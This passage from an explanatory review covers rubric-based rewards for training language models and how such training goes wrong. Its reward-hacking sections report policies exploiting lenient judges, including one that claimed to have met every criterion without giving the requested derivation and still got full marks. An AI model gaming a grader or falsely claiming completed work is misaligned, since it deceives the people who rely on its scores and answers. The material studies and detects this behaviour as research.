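The implicit rubric did best overall. Its relative improvement over the direct score was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The generic rubric did worse than the question-specific ones because, according to the researchers, it missed what each question required.

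A weakness of the medical result is that HealthBench resembles the training, since both use GPT-4o-mini to score answers against rubrics. The science result avoids this problem because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, but the gain is smaller and the test doesn't measure how well the model explains things.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The results show how much of the benefit comes from the rubric and how much from the reference answer.

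| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Reference score | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12, so reference answers and rubrics provide partly different information. The paper calls even the weakest rubric method significantly better than the reference score, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

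Weighting the criteria by importance did not help. A model trained on rubrics with no category labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with labels. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the minor criteria were useful.

Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. The researchers suggest that models are bad at writing them because it requires anticipating how answers will go wrong. One of their published examples, about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, is also worded backwards. It reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so with a positive weight, an answer would earn credit for omitting the warning.

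Rubrics also make it easier to use a small model as the judge. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of several sizes choose between an answer that practitioners had approved and a version of it with faults added on purpose. Every judge chose correctly more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write criteria that reflect professional judgment, but they are expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model working from reference answers produced rubrics that were at least as useful for training, but this only works for questions that already have good answers.

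A strong model can also write a rubric from the question alone. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the choice of model mattered less than access to a reference answer. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rubrics led to 31.9%. Rubrics from o3-mini led to 32.4% without references and 35.9% with them.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* uses GPT-5 to write rubrics from the question alone. It averages the rubric score with a rating of the whole answer, because an answer can meet separate criteria and still be incoherent. If a request includes a word limit or a required format, a program checks it and the result becomes a third part of the reward. Training with this reward improved all four models tested, by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly measure writing and following instructions, so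 they provide only indirect evidence about explanations.

The first draft of a rubric can be too vague to distinguish between answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes any that are redundant or misdirected. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the refined rubrics, its reward rose by 150% to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for ordinary model-written rubrics. The increases are not directly comparable, because each is measured on the rubrics used in training, but they do show that the refined rubrics left the policy room to keep improving. Models trained on the refined rubrics also did better on a separate benchmark.

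Retrieved documents can supply what the rubric's writer doesn't know. A question rarely reveals what evidence is available, so a model that starts from the question may miss important points. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, therefore start from the evidence. Their method has four stages:

1. A model takes a broad topic and retrieves documents about it.
2. It divides the topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, and keeps only those that the documents can answer.
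3. It uses the resulting tree to write both a research question and a rubric, so each factual criterion has documents to support it.
4. A second model checks that the criteria match the question and the evidence, then corrects or discards the faulty examples.

This produced 9,064 questions with rubrics. The method ensures that each rubric fits its question, but nobody had asked these questions, so they may not resemble those of ordinary users.

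### Revising the criteria during training

As the policy improves, its answers may all meet the same criteria, which then have no effect on the update. Some methods therefore revise the rubrics during training. Chen and colleagues describe OnlineRubrics, which compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy at each step and turns the differences into new criteria. DR Tulu, an open system that searches the web and writes research reports, also develops its rubrics from the policy's answers and from search results.

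Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that revising rubrics as the policy changes can create a feedback loop in which the criteria drift away from what people wanted. A fixed rubric avoids this drift, but anything it omits stays missing throughout training.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a well-made rubric can be enough without revision. Their model matched or beat DR Tulu with about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, roughly a thirteenth of what DR Tulu used. Both systems started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used similar training methods, but their training questions and search tools differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of revising the rubrics.

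### Ranking answers against each other

GRPO relies on differences in score within a group of answers, but a judge that marks each answer separately may give several of them the same score. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge use the rubric to compare answers directly.

In one version, the policy writes eight answers and the software pairs them at random for a knockout tournament. For each pair, the judge reads the question, the rubric and both answers, then picks a winner, which gets a point and goes through to the next round. After seven comparisons, the overall winner has three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each, and the others none. The software repeats the tournament with new pairings, adds up the points and rescales them so that the best answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

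Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on research questions and tested it on Deep Research Bench, which scores long reports. The untrained model scored 32.1. The best tournament setting reached 55.1 after two passes through the training data, while the best of the other methods reached 50.7.

That comparison overstates the benefit. The researchers tried ten tournament settings, which scored between 46.0 and 55.1 and averaged 51.8. They generally trained each setting once, so some of the variation may be due to chance. The same model also served as the judge in both training and testing.

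Tournaments are slow as well. One pass through the data took about 11 hours when the judge scored each answer separately, 68 hours with three tournaments per question, and 89 hours when the judge compared every pair. A ranking also doesn't show whether an answer is good, since the best of eight bad explanations still gets the full reward.

The experiment also casts doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' finding that one overall rating works better than a weighted sum. Yang and colleagues found the opposite with standard GRPO. After two passes, the model trained on separate marks scored 41.2, while the one trained on overall ratings scored 32.1, no better than before training. The best way to combine marks probably depends on the judge and the task.

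### Grounding and coverage

A rubric lists what an answer should contain, but a judge that checks only for those points ignores everything else in the answer. A model can therefore include several guesses at a fact and lose no points for the wrong ones. Rewarding an answer for avoiding unsupported claims has the opposite problem, because the model can score well by saying very little.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this trade-off by training the same models with different rewards. They scored two properties:

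- **Grounding (G)** is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. A sentence has support if it follows from a supplied document or, when there is no document, from reliable knowledge.
- **Coverage (C)** measures how many of the rubric's points the answer contains. Until an answer has all the required points, C is 0.8 times the share of them that it covers. After that, C is 0.8 plus 0.2 times the share of optional points.

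GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric for every question, and a third model merged the two into a list of up to 25 points. The training set had 4,000 questions, half of which came with a document. The researchers used GRPO with eight answers per question to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Some of the rewards include relevance (R), which is 1 if a judge prefers the new answer to one from the starting model and 0 if not. One also includes a small bonus for the number of supported sentences, whether or not they address the question. The table gives average results on four sets of test questions.

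| Reward used in training | Qwen grounding | Qwen coverage | Llama grounding | Llama coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.206 | 0.364 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.512 | 0.163 |
| Grounding, sentence bonus and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.496 | 0.223 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.149 | 0.528 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.499 | 0.457 |
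| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.382 | 0.461 |

Training Qwen3-4B with only the grounding reward nearly doubled its grounding but lowered its coverage. With only the rubric reward, coverage rose, but grounding fell by more than half. The number of factual sentences per answer went from 16 to about 12 with the grounding reward and 36 with the rubric reward.

The definition of grounding explains much of this. One unsupported sentence reduces G to 0, so every additional sentence adds risk. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of being supported, a 10-sentence answer would be fully grounded 60% of the time, and a 25-sentence answer only 28% of the time. In early runs with the grounding reward, the Llama model's answers became much shorter within a few updates, and the researchers had to add a fixed penalty for answers that were too short to judge.

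The sentence bonus was meant to encourage fuller answers, but coverage stayed below its starting level for both models. Any supported sentence earns the bonus, so the bonus doesn't specifically reward adding the missing ones.

About 70% of Qwen3-4B's average fall in coverage under the grounding reward came from one test set, which consists of requests for biographies from memory. Coverage on that set collapsed under every reward, including the rubric reward. Without that set, coverage under the grounding reward fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, and it rose slightly on two of the remaining three sets. The clearest trade-off was on questions with a supplied document, where grounding rose from 0.44 to 0.81 and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43. The Llama model provides stronger evidence of a trade-off, because its coverage fell on all four sets.

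The two judges' coverage scores also differed. On biographies written with a source text, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.82 with one judge and 0.36 with the other.

To balance the two goals, Wang and colleagues used the reward

0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R

Suppose one answer covers every point in the rubric and wins the relevance comparison, but contains an unsupported sentence. A second answer has no unsupported sentences, but it loses the comparison and covers only one of five required points, which gives it a coverage of 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16.

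| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with an unsupported sentence | 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.500 |
| Grounded, with one of five required points | 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.564 |

The sparse answer still gets the higher reward, because a fully grounded answer always scores at least 0.5 and any other answer scores at most 0.5. But the gap is only 0.064, while under the grounding reward it would be 1. Answers that contain an unsupported sentence can also get different combined rewards, and most answers contain one at the start of training. The policy can therefore learn to cover more points before it learns to write fully grounded answers.

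Training with this reward improved both models' grounding and coverage. Training on grounding and the rubric without relevance also improved both measures, and it left the Llama model better grounded than the full reward did. The relevance term helped mainly with creative writing. Before training, Qwen3-4B won 21% of creative writing comparisons with another model's work. It won 29% after training with all three terms, 18% without relevance, and 11% with the grounding reward alone. A policy that learns to avoid unsupported claims may therefore become more cautious even in tasks with no facts to get wrong.

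### Rubric rewards in developers' own reports

The clearest account from a large developer is in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek has replaced conventional reward models with rubrics. The model being trained also acts as the judge, so training improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek applies this method to specialist models for different domains, then trains the final model to match the specialists' token probabilities. The report covers the rubric reward in one paragraph, which omits who writes the criteria and how the judge combines them.

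*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a more limited use of checklists, in which a judge marks each criterion for a research report as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. For other open-ended answers, the judge compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer and applies a length penalty.

*GLM-5* (2026) divides the quality of general answers into correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality, and scores them with a mix of rules, reward models and language-model judges. These broad standards apply to all answers, so they are closer to Gunjal and colleagues' generic rubric than to a checklist written for one question, such as why bread goes stale.

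## How checklist training goes wrong and how to detect it

A policy trained on rubrics can earn more and more reward without giving better answers. This happens when the judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. It also happens when the rubric leaves out something that matters, because then even a perfect judge would reward a poor answer.

Both failures could happen with the stale bread rubric. A careless judge might decide that answer B explains how crystals make the crumb firm, when it only mentions crystals. An answer could also meet all five criteria and include a page of false claims about yeast without losing points. Researchers call both failures reward hacking, meaning that training raises the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

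### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Unlike noise, a judge's bias doesn't average out over many answers. If the judge gives higher scores for wordiness, flattery or claims of correctness, a policy can raise its reward through that bias alone.

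Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

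The researchers tested the policy every 25 updates. They counted a criterion as newly credited if the training judge marked it as met and had not done so at the previous test. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If a policy has just gained credit for criteria worth 20 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 13/20, or 65%. This is a cautious estimate, because a criterion counts toward the rate only if no panel member accepts it.

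| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In medical training with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 updates and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. The exploitation rate covers only new credit, so it may have risen partly because the policy had run out of real improvements. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points, so the problem is not confined to very small models.

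The panel also makes mistakes. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. A fairly small difference in accuracy can matter a lot in training, because the policy learns to produce answers that the judge misgrades.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sort them into three kinds of error, which were about equally common. The examples below illustrate these errors with the question about bread.

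| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion requires that starch crystallises and that this makes the crumb firm. The answer says only that starch crystallises. |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires the reason that warming softens bread. The answer only recommends warming it. |
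| Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% | The criterion requires that starch crystallises. The answer says that starch "changes with age". |

In all three types of error, the judge gives credit to an answer that leaves out a step in the mechanism, because the judge fills in the missing step itself. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

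### Answers that claim their own correctness

Some policies learn to score well by telling the judge that they have done what was asked. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. One policy replied that its answer presented each part of the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, but it didn't include the derivation. The judge, Qwen3-32B, still gave it full marks. A second policy wrote out the formulas and scored 0.648.

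The two policies differed in their training before reinforcement learning. The first learned to imitate complete answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubrics and was told to maximise its score. The second wrote its own answers and learned, at each token, to match the larger model's next-token probabilities, which were again computed with the rubric in view. After 600 reinforcement learning updates, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's.

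Wang and colleagues suspect that the first policy picked up claims of compliance from the larger model's answers, and that the judge then rewarded those claims. When they removed the instruction to maximise the score, a policy prepared by imitation learned a different way to exploit the judge. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it produced an outline that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance. The outline did neither, but the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

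To measure how much these tricks raised scores, the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time ignoring claims of correctness and quoting text to support each content criterion it marked as met. The judge's new verdicts lowered the first policy's average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and removing credit where the quoted text was missing or empty lowered it further to 0.404. The second policy's average barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers used this stricter grading only on finished answers, so we don't know what a policy trained with it would learn.

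### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

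| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly reward completeness. About 90% of their weight is for content an answer should include, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% is for avoiding faults. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its score on avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length.

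However, the graders who worked without rubrics were not neutral, because they had instructions to look carefully for factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. The result therefore shows that the two standards conflict, but not which answers patients would prefer.

On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, the trained policy's overall rating was 0.24 points below the untrained model's, compared with 1.02 points on the other questions. This fits the explanation that the rubrics give too little weight to faults. The researchers did not test this directly by training on rubrics with more penalties.

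### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the marks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum of marks, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage, based on detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, based on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these criteria is whether the answer makes an urgent referral clear.

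One test message reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek emergency care in a wordy answer.

A weighted sum may give no more credit for correctly deciding whether a baby needs urgent care than for including a reminder to give fluids. The reminder is much easier to produce, so the policy is more likely to learn it.

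The researchers could detect this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning added about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little.

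One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby has ten equally weighted criteria: four about urgency, three about care at home and three about the causes of fever. Answer A handles the urgency correctly but says little else. Answer B is fuller but never says when the baby needs to see a doctor.

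| | Urgency | Home care | Causes | Sum | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Answer B | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

Although B ranks higher by the sum, A does by the groups. But the groups don't show which criterion is critical, so B would have lost just as much for missing a minor point about urgency.

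Grouping also changes how much reward the policy gains by learning to meet one more criterion. Under the sum, the gain is always 0.1. With groups, it is the group's weight multiplied by the chance that the answer meets all the other criteria in the group. If the policy meets each of the other three urgency criteria half the time, independently, learning the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, learning the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29. Grouping therefore shifts reward from isolated facts to completing a part of the answer.

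### How much grouping recovered

The researchers tried several changes to the medical training, with three runs of each:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
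| One overall rating based on the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups, with the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length bias does not explain the loss.

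The rewritten groups come from the paper's own method, ProRubric, in which a language model turns each group of criteria into a short description of what a good answer achieves and adds a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. Giving partial credit for these groups scored 36.3 on appropriateness, about the same as all-or-nothing credit. Using the judge's single overall rating worked equally well. Apparently, it helped that no criterion earned credit on its own, and strict grouping is only one way to ensure that.

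The added criterion covers whether the answer responds to the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. Adding it recovered almost as much as grouping did, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics omit important faults. But it is also nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. Using both remedies gave the best result.

No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to its starting level. The software still adds the groups together, so extra material can still raise the reward, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. A model fine-tuned to imitate the answers that scored best on their rubrics did better on appropriateness, reaching 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

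The size of the fall depends on the judge. It was 8 points instead of 28 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another, so its figures are approximate too.

For other kinds of questions, the researchers graded answers on four general criteria, including whether the answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

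| Domain | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Science is the closest of these to ordinary explanations. Its rubrics require substantial steps, such as deriving a quantity, so answers earned nothing for merely naming a term. The policy's answers lost focus because it added correct but unrequested material. Grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

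Judges also disagreed about whether training had made the science answers worse. In blind comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90.3% of the time. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed those qualities differently. Training improved the writing answers under both rewards, and the researchers could not explain why.

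### Making the rubric harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random 30% to 50% of them at each update, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns credit only some of the time. It scores all the answers to a question on the same subset so that their rewards are comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen's answers to separate test questions. When no criteria were dropped, the stronger judge's score on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions.

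Dropout mostly slows the decline. On the medical questions, the score peaked at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers did worse still, averaging 27.0%.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If the software drops each of two similar criteria half the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, at least one still rewards the shortcut. Dropping similar criteria together improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains at all three model sizes.

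Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such gaps by having a language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

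The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers. Policies trained on the revised rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the researchers did not measure how often those policies exploited the judge.

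Revising the rubric during training risks removing criteria that still work. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces only the criteria that all of the policy's current answers fully meet, because those no longer affect the update. New criteria that penalised faults in the current answers raised the final score by 3.82 points over a fixed rubric, compared with 1.98 points for criteria that rewarded desirable qualities. This is consistent with the finding that rubrics contain too little about faults. But the policies wrote video scripts, and nobody has shown that the same holds for explanations.

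### Checks to run during training

A developer can catch most of these problems with a quality measure that isn't part of the training reward. The checks below start before the first update and end with choosing which version of the policy to keep.

1. **Edit some answers before training.** Delete the key step from one copy of an answer, and add an unexplained technical term to another. The reward should fall clearly for the first copy and hardly change for the second. If it doesn't, revise the rubric or the way the marks are combined.
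2. **Have a stronger judge grade a fixed set of test questions every 20 to 25 updates.** The size of the gap between the two judges matters less than its direction. A training judge that is always generous by the same amount can't make the stronger judge's score fall while its own rises.
3. **Calculate the exploitation rate if the two scores diverge.** Then read some of the wrongly credited criteria. If the judge keeps accepting half of a two-part criterion, for instance, rewrite that criterion or use a better judge.
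4. **Look for rewards that no longer separate the answers.** In Wang and colleagues' experiment, all eight answers received full credit for 41.2% of questions by update 600, so the rubric had nothing more to teach on those questions.
5. **Read the answers and track their form.** Warning signs include rapid growth in length, repeated headings, lists with little content and claims to have met the requirements. In the dropout experiments, every late answer to a science question from the policy trained without dropout ran into the length limit. A search for suspicious phrases can also flag good answers, so regrade those answers before drawing conclusions.
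6. **Compare the policy with the starting model without using the rubric.** Two judges that share a rubric also share its omissions, so the second and third checks can't detect them. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and use people who know the subject for at least some of the comparisons.
7. **Keep the version with the best independent results, which may not be the last one.** If a stronger judge is too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a substitute. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write that way unprompted. It was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score in all four main runs, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. This measure still depends on the rubric, so it can show when to stop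 but not what the rubric has left out.

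## Measuring the quality of finished answers

Anyone measuring the quality of an explanation has to decide who will judge it, what the judge will compare it with, and which qualities count. The judge may be an expert, a paid crowdworker, a forum user or a language model. The standard may be a reference answer, a set of documents, or another answer to the same question. These choices can change the result. For example, an expert may reject an answer for an error that most readers would miss.

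### What experts look for

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to compare about 140 pairs of answers to recent Reddit questions. Each pair set a popular Reddit answer against either a less popular one or one from GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph to justify each of their 260 choices.

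Experts preferred GPT-3's answer over the human one 61.8% of the time, averaged across fields. They preferred it 90% of the time in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the questions were the most complex and the human answers the longest. These differences are rough because some fields had only one expert. In fields with several experts, agreement between them ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, where 0 is chance. The researchers attribute the disagreement to experts giving different weight to different qualities, not to careless judging.

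To find out what those qualities were, they read 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 from WebGPT's annotators, who were not specialists. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the annotators 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the annotators'. The annotators relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which people can judge without knowing the subject. The most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy the answer was to follow. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups judged different questions and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention each quality.

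The researchers then tested 12 automatic metrics, programs that score answers, and none reliably predicted which answer people preferred overall. On the experts' comparisons, always picking the longer answer was right 68% of the time. The best metric, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on WebGPT's comparisons, was right 69% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. Metrics did better on single qualities. One that checks answers against documents identified the more factual of two WebGPT answers 69% of the time, but its predictions of overall preference were close to chance.

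Experts can also mark the faults in an answer instead of only choosing between two. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024), experts did this for human and GPT-4 answers to 698 questions. Both scored well on factual accuracy and relevance but worse on completeness and on the usefulness of their examples and links, some of which GPT-4 had made up. Experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time, but when several experts judged the same answers, their agreement averaged only 0.36 and was close to chance in physics. The experts also found false assumptions in about 40% of the questions on technology and economics. A good answer to such a question has to correct the false assumption, as the Reddit answer about jellyfish did.

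### Predicting preferences from nine qualities

Jahan and colleagues used their dataset of 1.3 million choices between two answers to find which qualities predict people's preferences. For a sample of about 5,000 comparisons, they scored both answers on nine qualities and then fitted a logistic regression. The regression multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores on each quality by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. The last column of the table, calculated from the weights, gives the chance that people prefer an answer that scores one point higher on that quality and the same on the rest.

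| Quality | Weight | Chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | 64% |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 60% |
| Conciseness | 0.17 | 54% |
| Use of an example | 0.12 | 53% |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 52% |
| Factual accuracy | 0.05 | 51% |
| Specificity | 0.04 | 51% |
| Grammar | −0.04 | 49% |
| Relevance | −0.31 | 42% |

The paper suggests that relevance has a negative weight because wordy answers scored high on relevance but still lost. The weight doesn't mean that people want irrelevant answers. Relevance probably also rises and falls with coherence and completeness, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

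This simple regression predicted people's choices 68.3% of the time. Three language-model judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, scored between 68.3% and 69.4%. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine qualities raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Evaluators can therefore get similar accuracy from a model whose weights they can inspect. However, the regression still depends on language models, because they supplied several of the nine scores, including those for coherence and completeness.

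Most of the 1.3 million comparisons come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In the source dataset, a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but still got a higher score. This accounts for the advantage of posting early, but voters may not have read both comments, and nobody asked them to check the facts. The tiny weight for factual accuracy may reflect what voters notice, or errors in the automatic accuracy score, so it isn't evidence that accuracy matters little in an explanation. Forum comments also differ from each other far more than two chat models' answers usually do, so the weights may not apply to comparisons between models.

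### Comparing answers with an expert-checked reference

A reference answer gives every judge the same standard. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,618 questions on 15 topics, each with a reference answer that experts had checked. The English questions came from recent posts on Explain Like I'm Five, and the Chinese ones came from exam papers that had not appeared online. Annotators used the references to compare pairs of answers to each question, choosing the more accurate and complete answer or declaring a tie. The 7,323 comparisons are difficult because the researchers chose answers of similar quality.

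One question is why drinking water doesn't make the pain of a kidney stone worse. According to the reference, extra urine helps push the stone out. One answer is that the extra fluid widens the tube and stops the stone from getting stuck, while the other is about the writer's time in hospital. Both are on topic, but the first is better because its mechanism is close to the reference's.

The researchers tested 17 metrics, and the table shows how often some of them matched the annotators' verdicts, averaged over the two languages.

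| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New human annotators with doctorates | 79.9% |
| o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.1% |
| Skywork reward model (Llama) | 54.0% |
| ROUGE (shared wording) | 52.6% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 47.7% |

In a separate comparison, GPT-5 reached 62.5%. These results don't include newer models, so the gap between people and current judges may be smaller.

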